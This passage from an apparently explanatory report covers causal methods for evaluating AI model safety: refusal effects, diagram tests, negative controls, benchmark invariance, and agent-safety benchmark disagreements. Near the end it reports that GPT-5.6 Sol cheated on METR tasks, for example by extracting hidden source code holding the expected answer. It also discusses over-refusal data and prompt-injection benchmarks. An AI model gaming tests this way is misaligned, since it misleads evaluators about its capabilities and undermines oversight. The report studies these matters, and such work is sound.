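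Jin and Syrgkanis also compared six ways of using the data to choose among 20 systems that summarise news articles. They measured regret, which is how much worse the recommended system scored than the best one, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 2,000 log entries and 20 randomised scores, the best methods that used the log had a regret of 0.0128, against 0.0170 for the experiment alone. With 200 randomised scores, the experiment alone was slightly better, at 0.0121 against 0.0128.

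A doubly robust correction nearly doubled the experiment-only method's error in estimating each system's average score, probably because weighting magnifies noise in small samples. The researchers created both the log and the experiment by resampling stored summaries, so the comparison doesn't show how the methods would perform on a real product's logs.

### How refusals affect continued use

In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) used real logs to estimate whether a refusal in the model's first reply makes people less likely to write again. Directly comparing refused and answered conversations would be misleading, because people who send risky requests are less likely to continue whatever the reply. For the open model Koala-13b, refused users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue before adjustment, but only about three points less likely after it.

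The method depends on randomness in the models' replies. For example, one request for a cartoon synopsis appeared ten times in the log of GPT-4's November 2023 release, which refused it nine times and complied once. Kireyev treats such variation as a natural experiment. He applied a doubly robust estimator that adjusts for a numerical representation of the first message and for a moderation score of its riskiness. The analysis covers only first messages with some moderation risk, and the effect is an average over the conversations in which the model refused. Three dated releases of GPT-4 on WildChat, a free chatbot that logs conversations for research, had these results:

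| GPT-4 release | Share refused | Effect of a refusal on continuing | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 4.1% | −17.4 points | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| November 2023 | 16.3% | −13.4 points | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| January 2024 | 9.3% | −9.8 points | −14.8 to −4.9 |

There is fairly good evidence that refusals reduced continued use for each release, but only weak evidence of a trend. The estimated effect shrank by 7.6 points between the first release and the last. If the samples are independent, the 95% interval for that change runs from about −4 to 20 points. The releases also served different people in different months, and each estimate covers only the requests that the release in question refused. Even for a single version of GPT-4o, the estimated effect was −7.6 points on general traffic and −2.9 on a riskier sample, though chance could explain that gap too.

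Multiplying each release's effect per refusal by the share of conversations it refused changes the ranking. The March 2023 release had the largest effect per refusal, but its refusals lowered continuation by only about 0.7 points across all the sampled conversations, compared with about 2.2 for November 2023 and 0.9 for January 2024.

### Hidden confounders and other limits

Near-identical requests may still differ in ways that the adjustment misses, such as a phrase that marks a jailbreak. Kireyev uses Rosenbaum bounds, a form of sensitivity analysis, to test how much this could matter. The bound Γ is how much a hidden factor would have to multiply the odds of refusal for one of two matched conversations before the result lost statistical significance. At Γ = 3, which Kireyev treats as strong, one conversation in a pair could have a 75% chance of being the refused one instead of 50%. Γ was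 6.3 for the March 2023 release, 3.3 for the November 2023 release, and below 3 for the January 2024 release.

These bounds apply only to estimates from matched pairs, which can differ from the doubly robust estimates in the table. The bound for Koala-13b also exceeded 3, although its doubly robust estimate was not clearly different from zero. For the January 2024 release, matching on wording and risk gave an effect of −3.8 points, much smaller in magnitude than −9.8.

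Continuing a conversation also doesn't mean the user is satisfied. Across the 13 datasets with precise enough estimates, 78% of non-empty messages after a refusal repeated the request or tried to get around the refusal. In a GPT-3.5 dataset where refusals seemed to increase continuation, 41% of the follow-up messages were empty, and these often led the model to produce what it had just refused. A stricter version may therefore drive some people away and lead others to retry, which would change the mix of later requests.

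The logs are in English and come from research platforms, so the sizes of the effects may not apply to consumer products. An AI judge labelled the refusals, and a second judge's labels gave smaller but still significant effects for all three GPT-4 releases. The wording of a refusal may also matter, since short refusals in the November 2023 release reduced continuation by 16.6 points and long ones by 9.6.

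The method also needs a model that sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers it. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of its risky requests, many of them so predictably that the 95% interval for its effect was 23 points wide. If safety training makes a new version's refusals more consistent, its logs will contain less of the variation needed to measure how those refusals affect users.

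## Which causal assumptions can be tested

Kireyev's estimates from chat logs assume that refused requests have no hidden differences from similar answered ones, and the logs cannot confirm this. Other causal assumptions have consequences that data could contradict. A causal diagram makes these consequences easy to find, because each missing arrow between two recorded variables implies that the two are independent, either outright or after conditioning on the right other variables.

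### Predictions from missing arrows

The rule for finding these independences is called d-separation. A path is any route along arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Conditioning on a set of variables Z blocks a path if either

- Z includes a variable on the path that isn't a collider there, or
- the path has a collider, and Z includes neither the collider nor anything it affects.

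If Z blocks every path between X and Y, the diagram implies X ⫫ Y | Z. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) calls this a testable restriction. *On the Logic of Causal Models* (2013) shows that d-separation finds every independence that follows from the diagram's assumptions. *Drawing and Analyzing Causal DAGs with DAGitty* (2015), the manual for a program that lists these independences, notes that diagrams with fewer arrows generally imply more predictions and are easier to refute.

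Suppose someone claims that the new version in the running example refuses more harmful requests only because it recognises more of them as harmful:

version → recognition → refusal

An evaluator could measure recognition by asking each version, in a separate conversation, whether the request is harmful. In the diagram, the only path from version to refusal goes through recognition, which implies that refusal is independent of version given recognition. The two versions should therefore refuse the same share of the requests they recognise as harmful, and should also match each other in the share they refuse of the rest.

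| | Old version | New version, if the diagram is right | New version, in data that refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests recognised as harmful | 75% | 80% | 75% |
| Refused when recognised | 85% | 85% | 90% |
| Refused when not recognised | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| Refused overall | 65% | 69% | 69% |

The overall refusal rate can't test the claim, because it is 69% in both of the new version's columns. In the last column, the versions differ by five points on recognised requests. With 1,000 requests per version, 750 of them recognised, the 95% interval for that difference runs from about 2 to 8 points.

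Such a result refutes the diagram without showing which part of it is wrong. The new version might have a lower threshold for refusing, which would add an arrow from version to refusal. Or blunt requests might be both easier to recognise and likelier to get a refusal:

version → recognition ← bluntness → refusal

Recognition is then a collider, and conditioning on it creates an association between version and refusal even if the version has no direct effect on refusal. Errors in measuring recognition could also leave a difference in refusal rates between versions.

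Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because two effects can cancel. *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* (Verma and Pearl, 1990) cites an argument that exact cancellation is so rare that researchers can assume it doesn't happen. That assumption is less safe for AI models, because developers tune them towards targets. If greater capability raised the refusal rate by ten percentage points and the developer then loosened the refusal boundary until the rate returned to 65%, version and refusal would look independent even though version affects refusal in two ways.

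Testing an independence is simple when the variables are yes or no, as they are here, but *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* warns that it is formally impossible in general. An analyst who conditions on a continuous capability score has to assume something about the shape of its relationship with refusal. If that assumption is wrong, the test can reject an independence that holds.

### Diagrams that fit the same data

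If a diagram passes every such test, other diagrams would pass too. Verma and Pearl call two diagrams equivalent if they can produce exactly the same probability distributions. They show that two diagrams are equivalent when they link the same pairs of variables, ignoring direction, and have the same colliders whose two causes aren't linked to each other. By this rule, version → recognition → refusal is equivalent to the same chain with both arrows reversed. The evaluator knows the reversed chain is wrong only because she chose which version got each request.

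The problem is worse when every variable has a direct link to every other. Compare the mediator diagram

version → capability → refusal  
version → refusal

with a confounder diagram

version ← capability → refusal  
version → refusal.

The confounder diagram could be right if a company trained several candidates and gave the new version number to the most capable one. Both diagrams have an arrow between every pair of variables, so neither implies any independence or has a collider with unlinked causes. The diagrams are therefore equivalent, and no amount of data on these three variables alone can distinguish them.

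Different causal assumptions can require different answers from the same table. Among the 100 public models discussed earlier, those with a new safety-training method refused eight points more than those without it, but only two points more among models of the same age. Suppose grouping the models by capability instead had given the same figures. If capability influenced which models got the method, the method's effect is two points and the other six are confounding. If the method raised capability, its total effect is eight points, six of them mediated by capability. *Equivalence of the mediation, confounding and suppression effect* (2000) states that mediation and confounding are statistically identical and that only conceptual grounds can distinguish them.

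### What can decide between them

Time order rules out causal arrows from later events to earlier ones. Safety training can affect a model's finished capability but not its base capability, so a developer who records both can tell which one might be a confounder. Time order doesn't rule out hidden common causes, though. Verma and Pearl describe a case in which every simple diagram that fits the data has an arrow from *a* to *b*, although *b* happened earlier. An unrecorded common cause of *a* and *b* would resolve the conflict.

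Background knowledge can also help researchers choose causal assumptions. A developer knows whether it gave its strongest models extra safety training, so it knows whether to draw an arrow from base capability to safety training in a causal diagram, but outsiders often have to guess.

An experiment can decide the matter without such knowledge. Suppose a developer assigns the safety-training method to training runs at random. The two diagrams become

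experiment → method → capability  
experiment → method ← capability.

If the method affects capability, runs randomly assigned to use it will differ in capability from runs assigned not to. If capability only influenced which runs got the method, random assignment removes that influence, and the two groups will have the same average capability. *Characterizing and Learning Equivalence Classes of Causal DAGs under Interventions* (2018) gives the general rule, which is to add a variable for each experiment, with an arrow to whatever the experiment changes, and then compare links and colliders as before.

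Experiments can also test a missing arrow directly. In an example from *Causality and Semantic Separation* (2026), a researcher believes that extra caffeine has no direct effect on students' grades once courseload is controlled. If changing caffeine at a fixed courseload changes grades, the diagram is false.

### Retraining, new seeds and added capability

The most informative check is to train two models whose recipes differ in one component, as OpenAI meant to do with its safe-completions pair. In the running example, suppose the new recipe gives a refusal rate of 69% with the added refusal examples and 62% without them. If the gap is too large to be chance, it refutes the claim that the examples had no effect. A difference in capability between the two models would also refute the claim that the examples did not affect capability.

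Training each recipe several times with different random seeds helps show whether the gap could be due to chance. If refusal rates vary between runs of the same recipe with a standard deviation of two percentage points, and the developer trains *k* runs of each recipe, the standard error of the gap is 2 × √(2/k) points. With four runs of each, the standard error is 1.4 points, which gives about an 80% chance of detecting a real four-point effect if the developer already knows the standard deviation. This requires training eight models, so it is feasible mainly for small ones.

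An easier way to change capability than retraining is to let the old version reason for longer, which might raise its capability score from 50 to 60. If each point of capability adds half a percentage point to the refusal rate, that rate should rise from 65% to 70%. If it rises only to 66%, the slope is 0.1, below the break-even slope of 0.2, and the new version's direct effect is probably positive.

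A test of 1,000 requests would be too small to show this, because the interval for the slope would run from about −0.1 to 0.3. With 10,000 requests, it would run from about 0.03 to 0.17. The estimate also applies only to capability gained by longer reasoning. Longer reasoning may separately raise refusal by giving a model more opportunity to apply its safety rules.

### Negative controls

A negative-control outcome is one that has no causal connection with the change under study but has the same sources of bias as the outcome of interest (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026, *Negative controls and how to use them*). If it differs between the groups, something other than the change is responsible.

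Stored replies make a good negative control for a change of grader. Suppose an evaluator tested the old version in January and the new one in July, with a commercial model as grader both times, and in July also regraded the old version's saved replies. Releasing a new version can't alter text saved in January, so the first condition holds. If the refusal rate on those replies rises from 65% to 68%, the grader now counts more of them as refusals, and this may explain three points of the four-point gap.

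The second condition is harder to meet. A grader might mistake long answers for refusals. The saved replies wouldn't reveal this error, but it would bias the gap between versions if the new one writes longer answers.

Comparisons of many public models need a different control. A researcher could compare models with and without a new safety-training method on arithmetic, to check whether the models with it come from better-funded developers. A large difference would suggest that the groups weren't comparable to begin with. This works only if the method doesn't affect arithmetic and whatever improves arithmetic also affects refusal, and both assumptions are debatable.

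Bots and colleagues advise researchers to state in advance which bias they expect, in which direction, and what they will count as no difference. They also describe a variant that uses many controls to estimate how wrong a method usually is. Its original publication used 37 controls in one application and 67 in another. Suppose 40 comparisons that should show no difference instead average three points, with a spread of two points beyond sampling error. A four-point gap with a standard error of 1.2 would ordinarily have a p-value of about 0.001. Against this record of error, it is

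(4 − 3) / √(2² + 1.2²) = 0.43

standard deviations from what bias alone would produce, for a p-value of about 0.67. The calculation assumes that the biases follow a normal distribution and that the comparison of interest is no more biased than the controls.

*Negative controls*, an article on the method's caveats, points out that bias in a negative control doesn't prove confounding, since selection or measurement error could also cause it. Two biases in opposite directions can also cancel out, so that the control shows none.

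### Setting a property of the training data

Researchers rarely know the true diagram behind a language model's behaviour, so they can't easily tell how wrong an uncontrolled comparison is. Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, avoided this problem by building the whole process themselves. They used probabilistic automata, simple machines that generate strings of symbols by moving between states with fixed probabilities, and trained small language models on the strings. Their diagram is:

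automaton → dataset → trained model → performance  
automaton → performance

They wanted to know how performance depends on the number of times a particular symbol appears in the dataset. The uncontrolled method is to generate many datasets and group them by that number. This is conditioning, and it over-represents the automata that naturally produce each number. The researchers compared it with intervening, which means making every automaton produce a dataset with the chosen number. In symbols, the two quantities are

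E[M | D ∈ P] and E[M | do(D ∈ P)],

where M is performance, D is the dataset, P is the set of datasets with the chosen property, and *do* marks an intervention.

Made-up error rates show how the two can disagree. Suppose half of all automata are easy to learn and half are hard. Easy ones produce 100 occurrences of the symbol 90% of the time and 300 otherwise, and hard ones do the reverse:

| | 100 occurrences | 300 occurrences |
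|---|---|---|
| Error on easy automata | 20% | 10% |
| Error on hard automata | 50% | 30% |
| Average when conditioning | 23% | 28% |
| Average when intervening | 35% | 20% |

More examples help with both kinds of automaton, but the conditional averages suggest that they hurt.

Snæbjarnarson and colleagues found such a reversal with randomly generated 50-state automata. When they controlled how often a chosen symbol occurred, error on that symbol fell as it became more common. In the uncontrolled data, error rose until about 250 occurrences and then fell. They explain that the automata that naturally produced few occurrences were easier to learn. Comparing public models by how many refusal examples their developers used could mislead in the same way, because developers may add the most examples to the models that are hardest to make safe.

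The experiment clearly shows that conditioning can mislead, but not how large the error would be for commercial models. Each architecture had a single size, and the researchers could count symbols exactly, whereas counting refusal examples in ordinary text would require approximate labels. In one experiment, they trained ten models of each architecture per dataset and reported only the best, which favours architectures whose results vary more.

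Nobody seems to have published a count of how many AI evaluation papers include a causal diagram. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues say that research on language models' behaviour has put relatively little emphasis on causal approaches, which suggests that few papers include one.

### Whether a score means the same thing for both versions

All these checks assume that the test measures the same trait in every model. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, use a standard definition of this property, measurement invariance:

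F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y) for all values of X, *y* and *g*.

Here X is the observed score, ξ is the underlying trait, *g* is the group a model belongs to, and F is the distribution of scores. Among models with the same level of the trait, the distribution of scores should not depend on the group.

Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers can't assume this even between language models, because developers fine-tune them on different data. MMLU, for example, has about 14,000 questions, of which 1,763 are on law and 303 on chemistry. A ten-point gain in law therefore raises the total score by about 1.3 points, while the same gain in chemistry raises it by 0.2. A model fine-tuned on legal questions would score higher without being more capable in general.

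Differential item functioning, or DIF, is a failure of invariance on a single question. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, looked for it across five families of models (Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi). In simplified notation, their equation is

P(correct) = σ(η + b + δ),

where σ is the logistic function, η reflects the model's abilities on that question, *b* is how easy the question is, and δ is the family's advantage on it. If η + b is 0, a model in a family with δ = 0.5 answers correctly 62% of the time and one in a family with δ = −0.5 does so 38% of the time.

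Zheng and Yang then built shorter tests from the half of the questions with the least DIF, keeping the mix of subjects and difficulty. They chose the questions using models from one set of owners and scored models from the other owners, so that the questions wouldn't be chosen to suit the models being scored. They took pairs of models from different families whose scores on the full test were within one percentage point of each other, and counted how often the shorter tests reversed their order. For comparison, they made 1,000 random subtests of the same length and mix.

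| Benchmark | Pairs reversed, low-DIF questions | Pairs reversed, random questions (median) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On four of the five benchmarks, removing the high-DIF questions reversed far more close pairs than chance would. The overall rankings barely changed, as 2.5% to 4.2% of all cross-family pairs reversed. Zheng and Yang conclude that a lead of less than one point needs evidence that it doesn't depend on the choice of questions.

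The cause of the reversals is uncertain. No family gained consistently, and family names may stand for differences in architecture, training data or other practices. Differences in capability that the equation did not capture could also look like DIF. When the researchers estimated ability by another method, the excess over random subtests fell from 17–29 points to 8–23 points on the same four benchmarks.

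Successive versions from one developer usually belong to the same family, and within a family the excess was only about ten points. These benchmarks measure capability, so it is still unknown how often safety rankings would reverse.

DIF analysis also misses changes that affect every question equally, because it only finds questions on which a group does unusually well compared with its results on the others. If the new version recognised every safety prompt as a test and became equally more cautious on all of them, no prompt would stand out, and the analysis would count the whole shift as a real improvement.

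### Sensitivity to what no one can test

When an assumption cannot be tested, an analyst can still calculate how wrong it would have to be to change the conclusion. The break-even slope does this for capability, and Kireyev's Rosenbaum bounds do it for hidden differences between chats.

The E-value, a measure from epidemiology, applies to ratios. It is how strongly a hidden confounder would have to be associated with both the treatment and the outcome to explain the whole result. For an observed ratio R above 1,

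E = R + √(R × (R − 1)).

In the example of 100 public models, those with the new method refused 70% of harmful requests and the others refused 62%, a ratio of 1.13. The E-value is 1.51, which means that a hidden trait could account for the entire gap if it were 1.51 times as common among models with the method and multiplied the refusal rate by 1.51.

A strong link on one side can make up for a weak one on the other. If the trait is *s* times as common in one group and multiplies refusal by *t*, it can inflate the ratio by at most

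st / (s + t − 1).

Newer models were four times as common in the group with the method, and being newer multiplied refusal by about 1.17. Together these give a ratio of 1.12, close to the observed 1.13. A reader who compared 1.17 with the E-value of 1.51 might wrongly dismiss model age as too weak to matter.

The E-value also depends on which outcome the analyst counts. For the same data, it is 1.85 when calculated from failures to refuse (38% against 30%). It doesn't measure how likely a confounder of that strength is, and it doesn't account for a biased grader or the selection of released models.

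Another option is to calculate bounds on the method's average effect. Half of the 100 models used the method, and nobody knows what they would have scored without it, or what the other half would have scored with it. If each of those unknown averages could be anything from 0% to 100%, the average effect is between −46 and +54 points. This range requires no causal assumption, but it is too wide to be useful in practice.

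An analyst can narrow the range of possible effects by assuming something about the missing scores. If she assumes that the models with the method would have refused between 62% and 72% of requests without it, the method's effect on them is between −2 and +8 points. The effect is positive only if those models would have refused less than 70% without the method, and readers can judge that assumption for themselves.

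### Few models, closely related

Tests of a diagram's predictions across models need many independent models, which are scarce. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but that many derived from very few pre-trained ones. If *n* models fall into equal groups of *m* relatives, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information about an average as

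n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent models. Suppose the 4,500 came from 20 pre-trained models, with a correlation of 0.5 among relatives. They would be worth about 40.

With 40 independent models, a real correlation of 0.2 would reach statistical significance only about a quarter of the time. The test would therefore usually fail to detect that a diagram had wrongly left out the corresponding arrow. Keeping one model per developer and family, as Zheng and Yang did when they compared rankings, removes many near-duplicates but leaves fewer models to test. For the leading commercial models, which come from a few companies, experiments on individual models can test more causal assumptions than correlations across models can.

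## When reasonable analyses disagree

Careful analysts can study the same models and report opposite results. They may be answering different questions, as when one reports a total effect and another a direct effect, or using different measures of safety. They may make different causal assumptions, as in Lord's paradox. Or the data may be so noisy that each analysis could have produced either result. More data of the same kind resolves only disagreements due to noise.

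### An audit of agent-safety benchmarks

Wang and colleagues, whose correlations between capability and safety appeared earlier, mainly wanted to know whether one safety benchmark for agents (models that act through software tools) could stand in for another. They ran up to 22 models on four benchmarks:

- R-Judge, in which a model reads records of an agent's actions and says whether they are unsafe
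- InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material its tools return
- AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes
- AgentDojo, a second test of hidden instructions, which only five models took.

Some models failed to produce usable results on some tests, so each analysis has its own set of models. Eighteen models completed the first three benchmarks.

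The researchers used partial rank correlations to adjust for capability. They ranked the models on two scores and on capability, used regression to remove the part of each score's ranking that capability predicts, and correlated what was left. The textbook formula is

ρ(A, B | C) = (ρ_AB − ρ_AC ρ_BC) / √((1 − ρ_AC²)(1 − ρ_BC²)),

where A and B are the scores, C is capability and ρ is a rank correlation. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.5 with each other and 0.6 with capability, the partial correlation is (0.5 − 0.36)/0.64 = 0.22.

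Wang and colleagues ranked the residuals again before correlating them. On the 18-model panel, the partial correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was 0.41 for R-Judge and 0.47 for InjecAgent. The textbook method, which skips the second ranking, gave 0.49 and 0.41, reversing their order. Both methods are reasonable, and with so few models the difference between the two benchmarks is well within noise.

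### Changing the metric

The 0.41 for R-Judge uses only a model's accuracy on safe records. Other ways of scoring the same answers from the same 18 models gave these results:

| R-Judge score | Partial correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on safe records | +0.41 |
| Average of accuracy on safe and unsafe records | +0.19 |
| F1 | −0.29 |
| Accuracy on unsafe records | −0.46 |

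The scores measure different things. A model that is quick to call a record unsafe will do well on unsafe records and badly on safe ones, so a link between that tendency and blackmail would appear with opposite signs in the first and last rows. But there may be no link, since none of these partial correlations is statistically significant. With 18 models, one would have to reach about 0.48 in either direction.

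F1, the benchmark's official score, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" scores

F1 = 2π/(1 + π).

In R-Judge, the share of unsafe cases (π) is 0.527, so calling every case unsafe gives an F1 score of 0.69. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower. An update that made one of those five call everything unsafe would look like an improvement on F1, but the average of its accuracies on safe and unsafe cases would fall to 0.5, the level of guessing.

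### Changing the models

An early analysis of seven models found a correlation of −0.64 between accuracy on R-Judge's safe records and safety on AgentHarm. Wang and colleagues interpreted this as a trade-off, but with eighteen models the correlation was +0.02. Noise alone could explain the early result, since about a quarter of random seven-model subsets of the eighteen had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The larger sample doesn't establish that the correlation is zero either, because leaving out one company's models gave correlations from −0.22 to +0.39, depending on the company.

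As described earlier, the correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks shifted from −0.44 to −0.16 when the researchers added 19 models. This shift could also be chance, since its 95% interval, −0.25 to +0.78, includes zero. The researchers added the models in two batches, and the correlation was +0.54 among the first six and +0.01 among the other 13. A different mix of companies doesn't seem to explain the shift, because subsets of the larger panel with the original mix had a median correlation of −0.17. Newer models might really differ from older ones, but 40 models are too few to tell.

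Before collecting the second batch, Wang and colleagues predicted that the whole-panel correlation would be between −0.20 and +0.25 and that its interval would exclude −0.44. The estimate fell within that range, but its interval, from −0.54 to +0.22, included −0.44.

The correlation between safety on AgentHarm and resistance to jailbreaks held up better. It was 0.72 after adjustment for capability, and 0.67 when the researchers replaced AgentHarm's score with a refusal rate from another grader. Two models had no AgentHarm score, but the correlation stayed between 0.46 and 0.78 for every possible pair of values. Some of those values would still widen the interval enough to include zero. Agreement between the two tests is also unsurprising, because both measure compliance with harmful requests.

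### Pooled and within-family results

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 72 models on planning the actions of a simulated hospital robot. Each model received 270 harmful instructions, such as giving one patient another's medication, and a harmless rewrite of each. The paper measured how often the models' responses to harmful instructions violated medical ethics and how often the models refused harmless ones.

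Across all 72 models, the correlation between violations and over-refusal was only −0.10, so there was no sign of a trade-off. But among the seven Claude models (−0.89) and among the seven Gemini models (−0.82), those with fewer violations over-refused more.

These results apply to different questions. Suppose one developer's two models have violation rates of 10% and 20%, another's have 60% and 70%, and each pair has over-refusal rates of 30% and 10%, respectively. The correlation between violations and over-refusals is −1 within each family but only about −0.2 across all four models, because the two developers' violation rates differ so much. This is close to Simpson's paradox. The pooled figure is useful to a hospital choosing among all the models, while the within-family figure is closer to what a developer might expect from making its next version more cautious.

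The within-family evidence is only suggestive. Nakao and Takemoto looked for these correlations after noticing the pattern in the same data. They didn't correct for multiple comparisons, and a standard correction for the study's six named families would leave only the Claude result significant. Each family also includes models of different sizes and product lines, so the correlations don't isolate the effect of an update.

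In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) audited 21 open-weight models and found a correlation of −0.03 between over-refusal and harmful compliance (giving an unsafe answer to a harmful prompt). They conclude that the two are effectively independent. With only 21 models, however, the 95% interval runs from about −0.46 to +0.41, so the result is also consistent with a considerable trade-off.

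Direct comparisons of versions are more informative. On OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal that also includes some harmful prompts, the audit found:

| | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 3.67% | 0.46% |
| Qwen 2 (7B) | 2.91% | 0.33% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 0.80% | 0.16% |

Both updates reduced over-refusal by about 70%, and the changes in harmful compliance are well within the margins of error. A developer can therefore greatly reduce over-refusal without a detectable increase in harmful compliance on the same test, at least when harmful compliance is already rare.

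The choice of grader affects measured harmful compliance much more than measured over-refusal. Two AI graders gave over-refusal rates that correlated at 0.99, but their harmful compliance rates correlated at only 0.36. On a set of hateful statements, one grader put Llama 3.1's harmful compliance at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. The graders differed mainly on partial or heavily qualified answers, so they were using different measures of harm. Al Hasan and Biswas read 50 replies on which the graders disagreed to try to settle the matter, and report siding with one grader 47 times and the other 41 times. If the graders disagreed on all 50, those counts can't both be right, because a single label can match only one grader.

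### Whether the developer matters

The robot study and the refusal audit also seem to conflict on what makes model families differ. Al Hasan and Biswas say that refusal and compliance are stable within families, and they attribute this to each developer's post-training. Nakao and Takemoto found that family explained no further variation among 45 open-weight models once they adjusted for size and release date.

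The adjusted result depends on the causal assumption that release date represents progress shared by the whole industry. If newer models are safer because particular developers improved their safety training, adjusting for date removes part of the effect of those improvements. Model family and release date are also correlated in this sample, because the Llama models stop at Llama 3.2 while the Qwen models continue to Qwen 3.5. Nakao and Takemoto call the result suggestive because the analysis included only four families.

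The evidence for stability is weak too. Al Hasan and Biswas describe Llama's over-refusal on the hateful statements as rising from 6.62% in Llama 2 to 8.61% in Llama 3.1, but they measured 17.08% in Llama 3, the version in between. They found no statistically significant differences between the Llama and Qwen families.

### Fourteen models and three evaluations

In a five-day project in 2026, trainee researchers tested 14 models for dishonesty, attempts at persuasion and sycophancy. A model could look badly misaligned on the honesty test and fine on the sycophancy test. The tests measure different things, so averaging the three scores would hide the disagreement.

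The group also had another model write 26 variations of each prompt that were meant to keep its meaning. The effects were inconsistent across models and tests, and much of this was probably noise. The group used only two or three original prompts per test, with 20 replies to each original and four to each variation. For a single prompt with a yes-or-no outcome, the standard error of the difference can be as large as

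√(0.25/20 + 0.25/4) = 0.27,

or 27 percentage points.

Some of the effects were probably real. On the sycophancy test, nearly every model's score changed more when the group changed the wording than when it repeated the same prompt. Hypothetical framing raised sycophancy most consistently. But 26 variations on three tests give up to 78 effects, and about four of those would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

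### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI capabilities, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, at which a model succeeds half the time. If *t* is the length of a task, the method fits

P(success) = σ(α − β log t)

to the results of more than 100 software tasks and finds the *t* at which the curve crosses 50%, which is exp(α/β).

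Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The time horizon depends on how METR counts such runs:

| Cheating runs count as | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

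METR counts cheating as failure by default. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that, under this rule, Sol was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. If cheating counted as success, Sol would be far ahead of both.

The failure rule measures how well Sol completes tasks within the rules, which matters to a customer who needs working software. The success rule measures how well it gets a passing score by any means. Treating the cheating runs as missing is meant to estimate what Sol could do if it didn't cheat. This requires the causal assumption that, on tasks of equal length, Sol would have done as well without cheating in the runs where it cheated as it did in the other runs. That assumption is doubtful if Sol cheats when it is stuck.

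Suppose that in ten runs on long tasks, Sol cheats six times, succeeds honestly twice and fails honestly twice. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the cheating runs are excluded and 80% if cheating counts as success. If Sol had been unable to cheat, its success rate could have been anywhere from 20% to 80%. Rerunning the tasks with the loopholes closed would measure that rate directly.

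Discarding the runs also left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval reaches 11,400 hours. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that any estimate above 16 hours is unreliable with the current tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities.

The scoring rule would also affect any adjustment for capability. If an evaluator measured capability by time horizon and counted cheating as failure, a version that cheated more would look less capable. Her capability measure would then partly reflect the safety problem she wanted to study.

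### Running every defensible analysis

METR's three figures are a small example of a multiverse analysis, in which researchers run every defensible combination of choices and report all the results. For example, four scoring rules, three panels and two formulas would make 24 analyses. Short and colleagues (2026) note in *Multicurious* that researchers' choices are often defensible but seldom have a strong theoretical basis. According to *The Many Worlds of Analysis*, a multiverse shows how much a result depends on the evidence and how much on the researcher's choices.

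The refusal audit's published OR-Bench results, which list 22 models, can serve as an example. Two choices are whether to correlate the rates themselves or their ranks, and whether to include Airavata, an Indian model that refused 40.7% of harmless prompts when no other model refused more than 11.2%. The correlations between over-refusal and harmful compliance are:

| | All 22 models | Without Airavata |
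|---|---|---|
| Correlation of rates | −0.02 | −0.38 |
| Correlation of ranks | −0.32 | −0.40 |

The audit's near-zero figure is poor evidence of independence because it depends on a single model and on a formula that is sensitive to extreme values. None of the four correlations in the table is statistically significant, so the table doesn't establish a trade-off either.

Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, object that multiverse analysis treats alternatives as equally reasonable when some may not be. They distinguish choices that are equivalent in principle, choices that are not, and choices whose equivalence is uncertain. For the uncertain choices, they recommend an openly exploratory multiverse.

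In the running example, the refusal rate rose by four points, and with a slope of 0.5 the direct effect was −6. A multiverse with ten unadjusted and ten adjusted analyses might give an average of −1, which is neither the overall change nor the direct effect. Adding ten more adjusted analyses would pull the average towards −6 without adding any evidence. A multiverse can also mislead when most of its analyses adjust incorrectly. Among the 100 public models discussed earlier, a training method seemed to add eight points before adjustment for model age and two points after it. If eight of ten analyses left out age, most of the multiverse would agree on the wrong answer.

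In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman distinguish between using a multiverse to reflect on an analysis, to persuade others and to draw serious inferences. They warn that a multiverse can fail to persuade when researchers disagree. For example, someone who thinks adjusting for capability is a mistake won't be convinced by 50 analyses that all do it. The sensible course is to settle on the causal question first, rule out analyses that can't answer it, and vary only the choices that remain.

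### A reporting template

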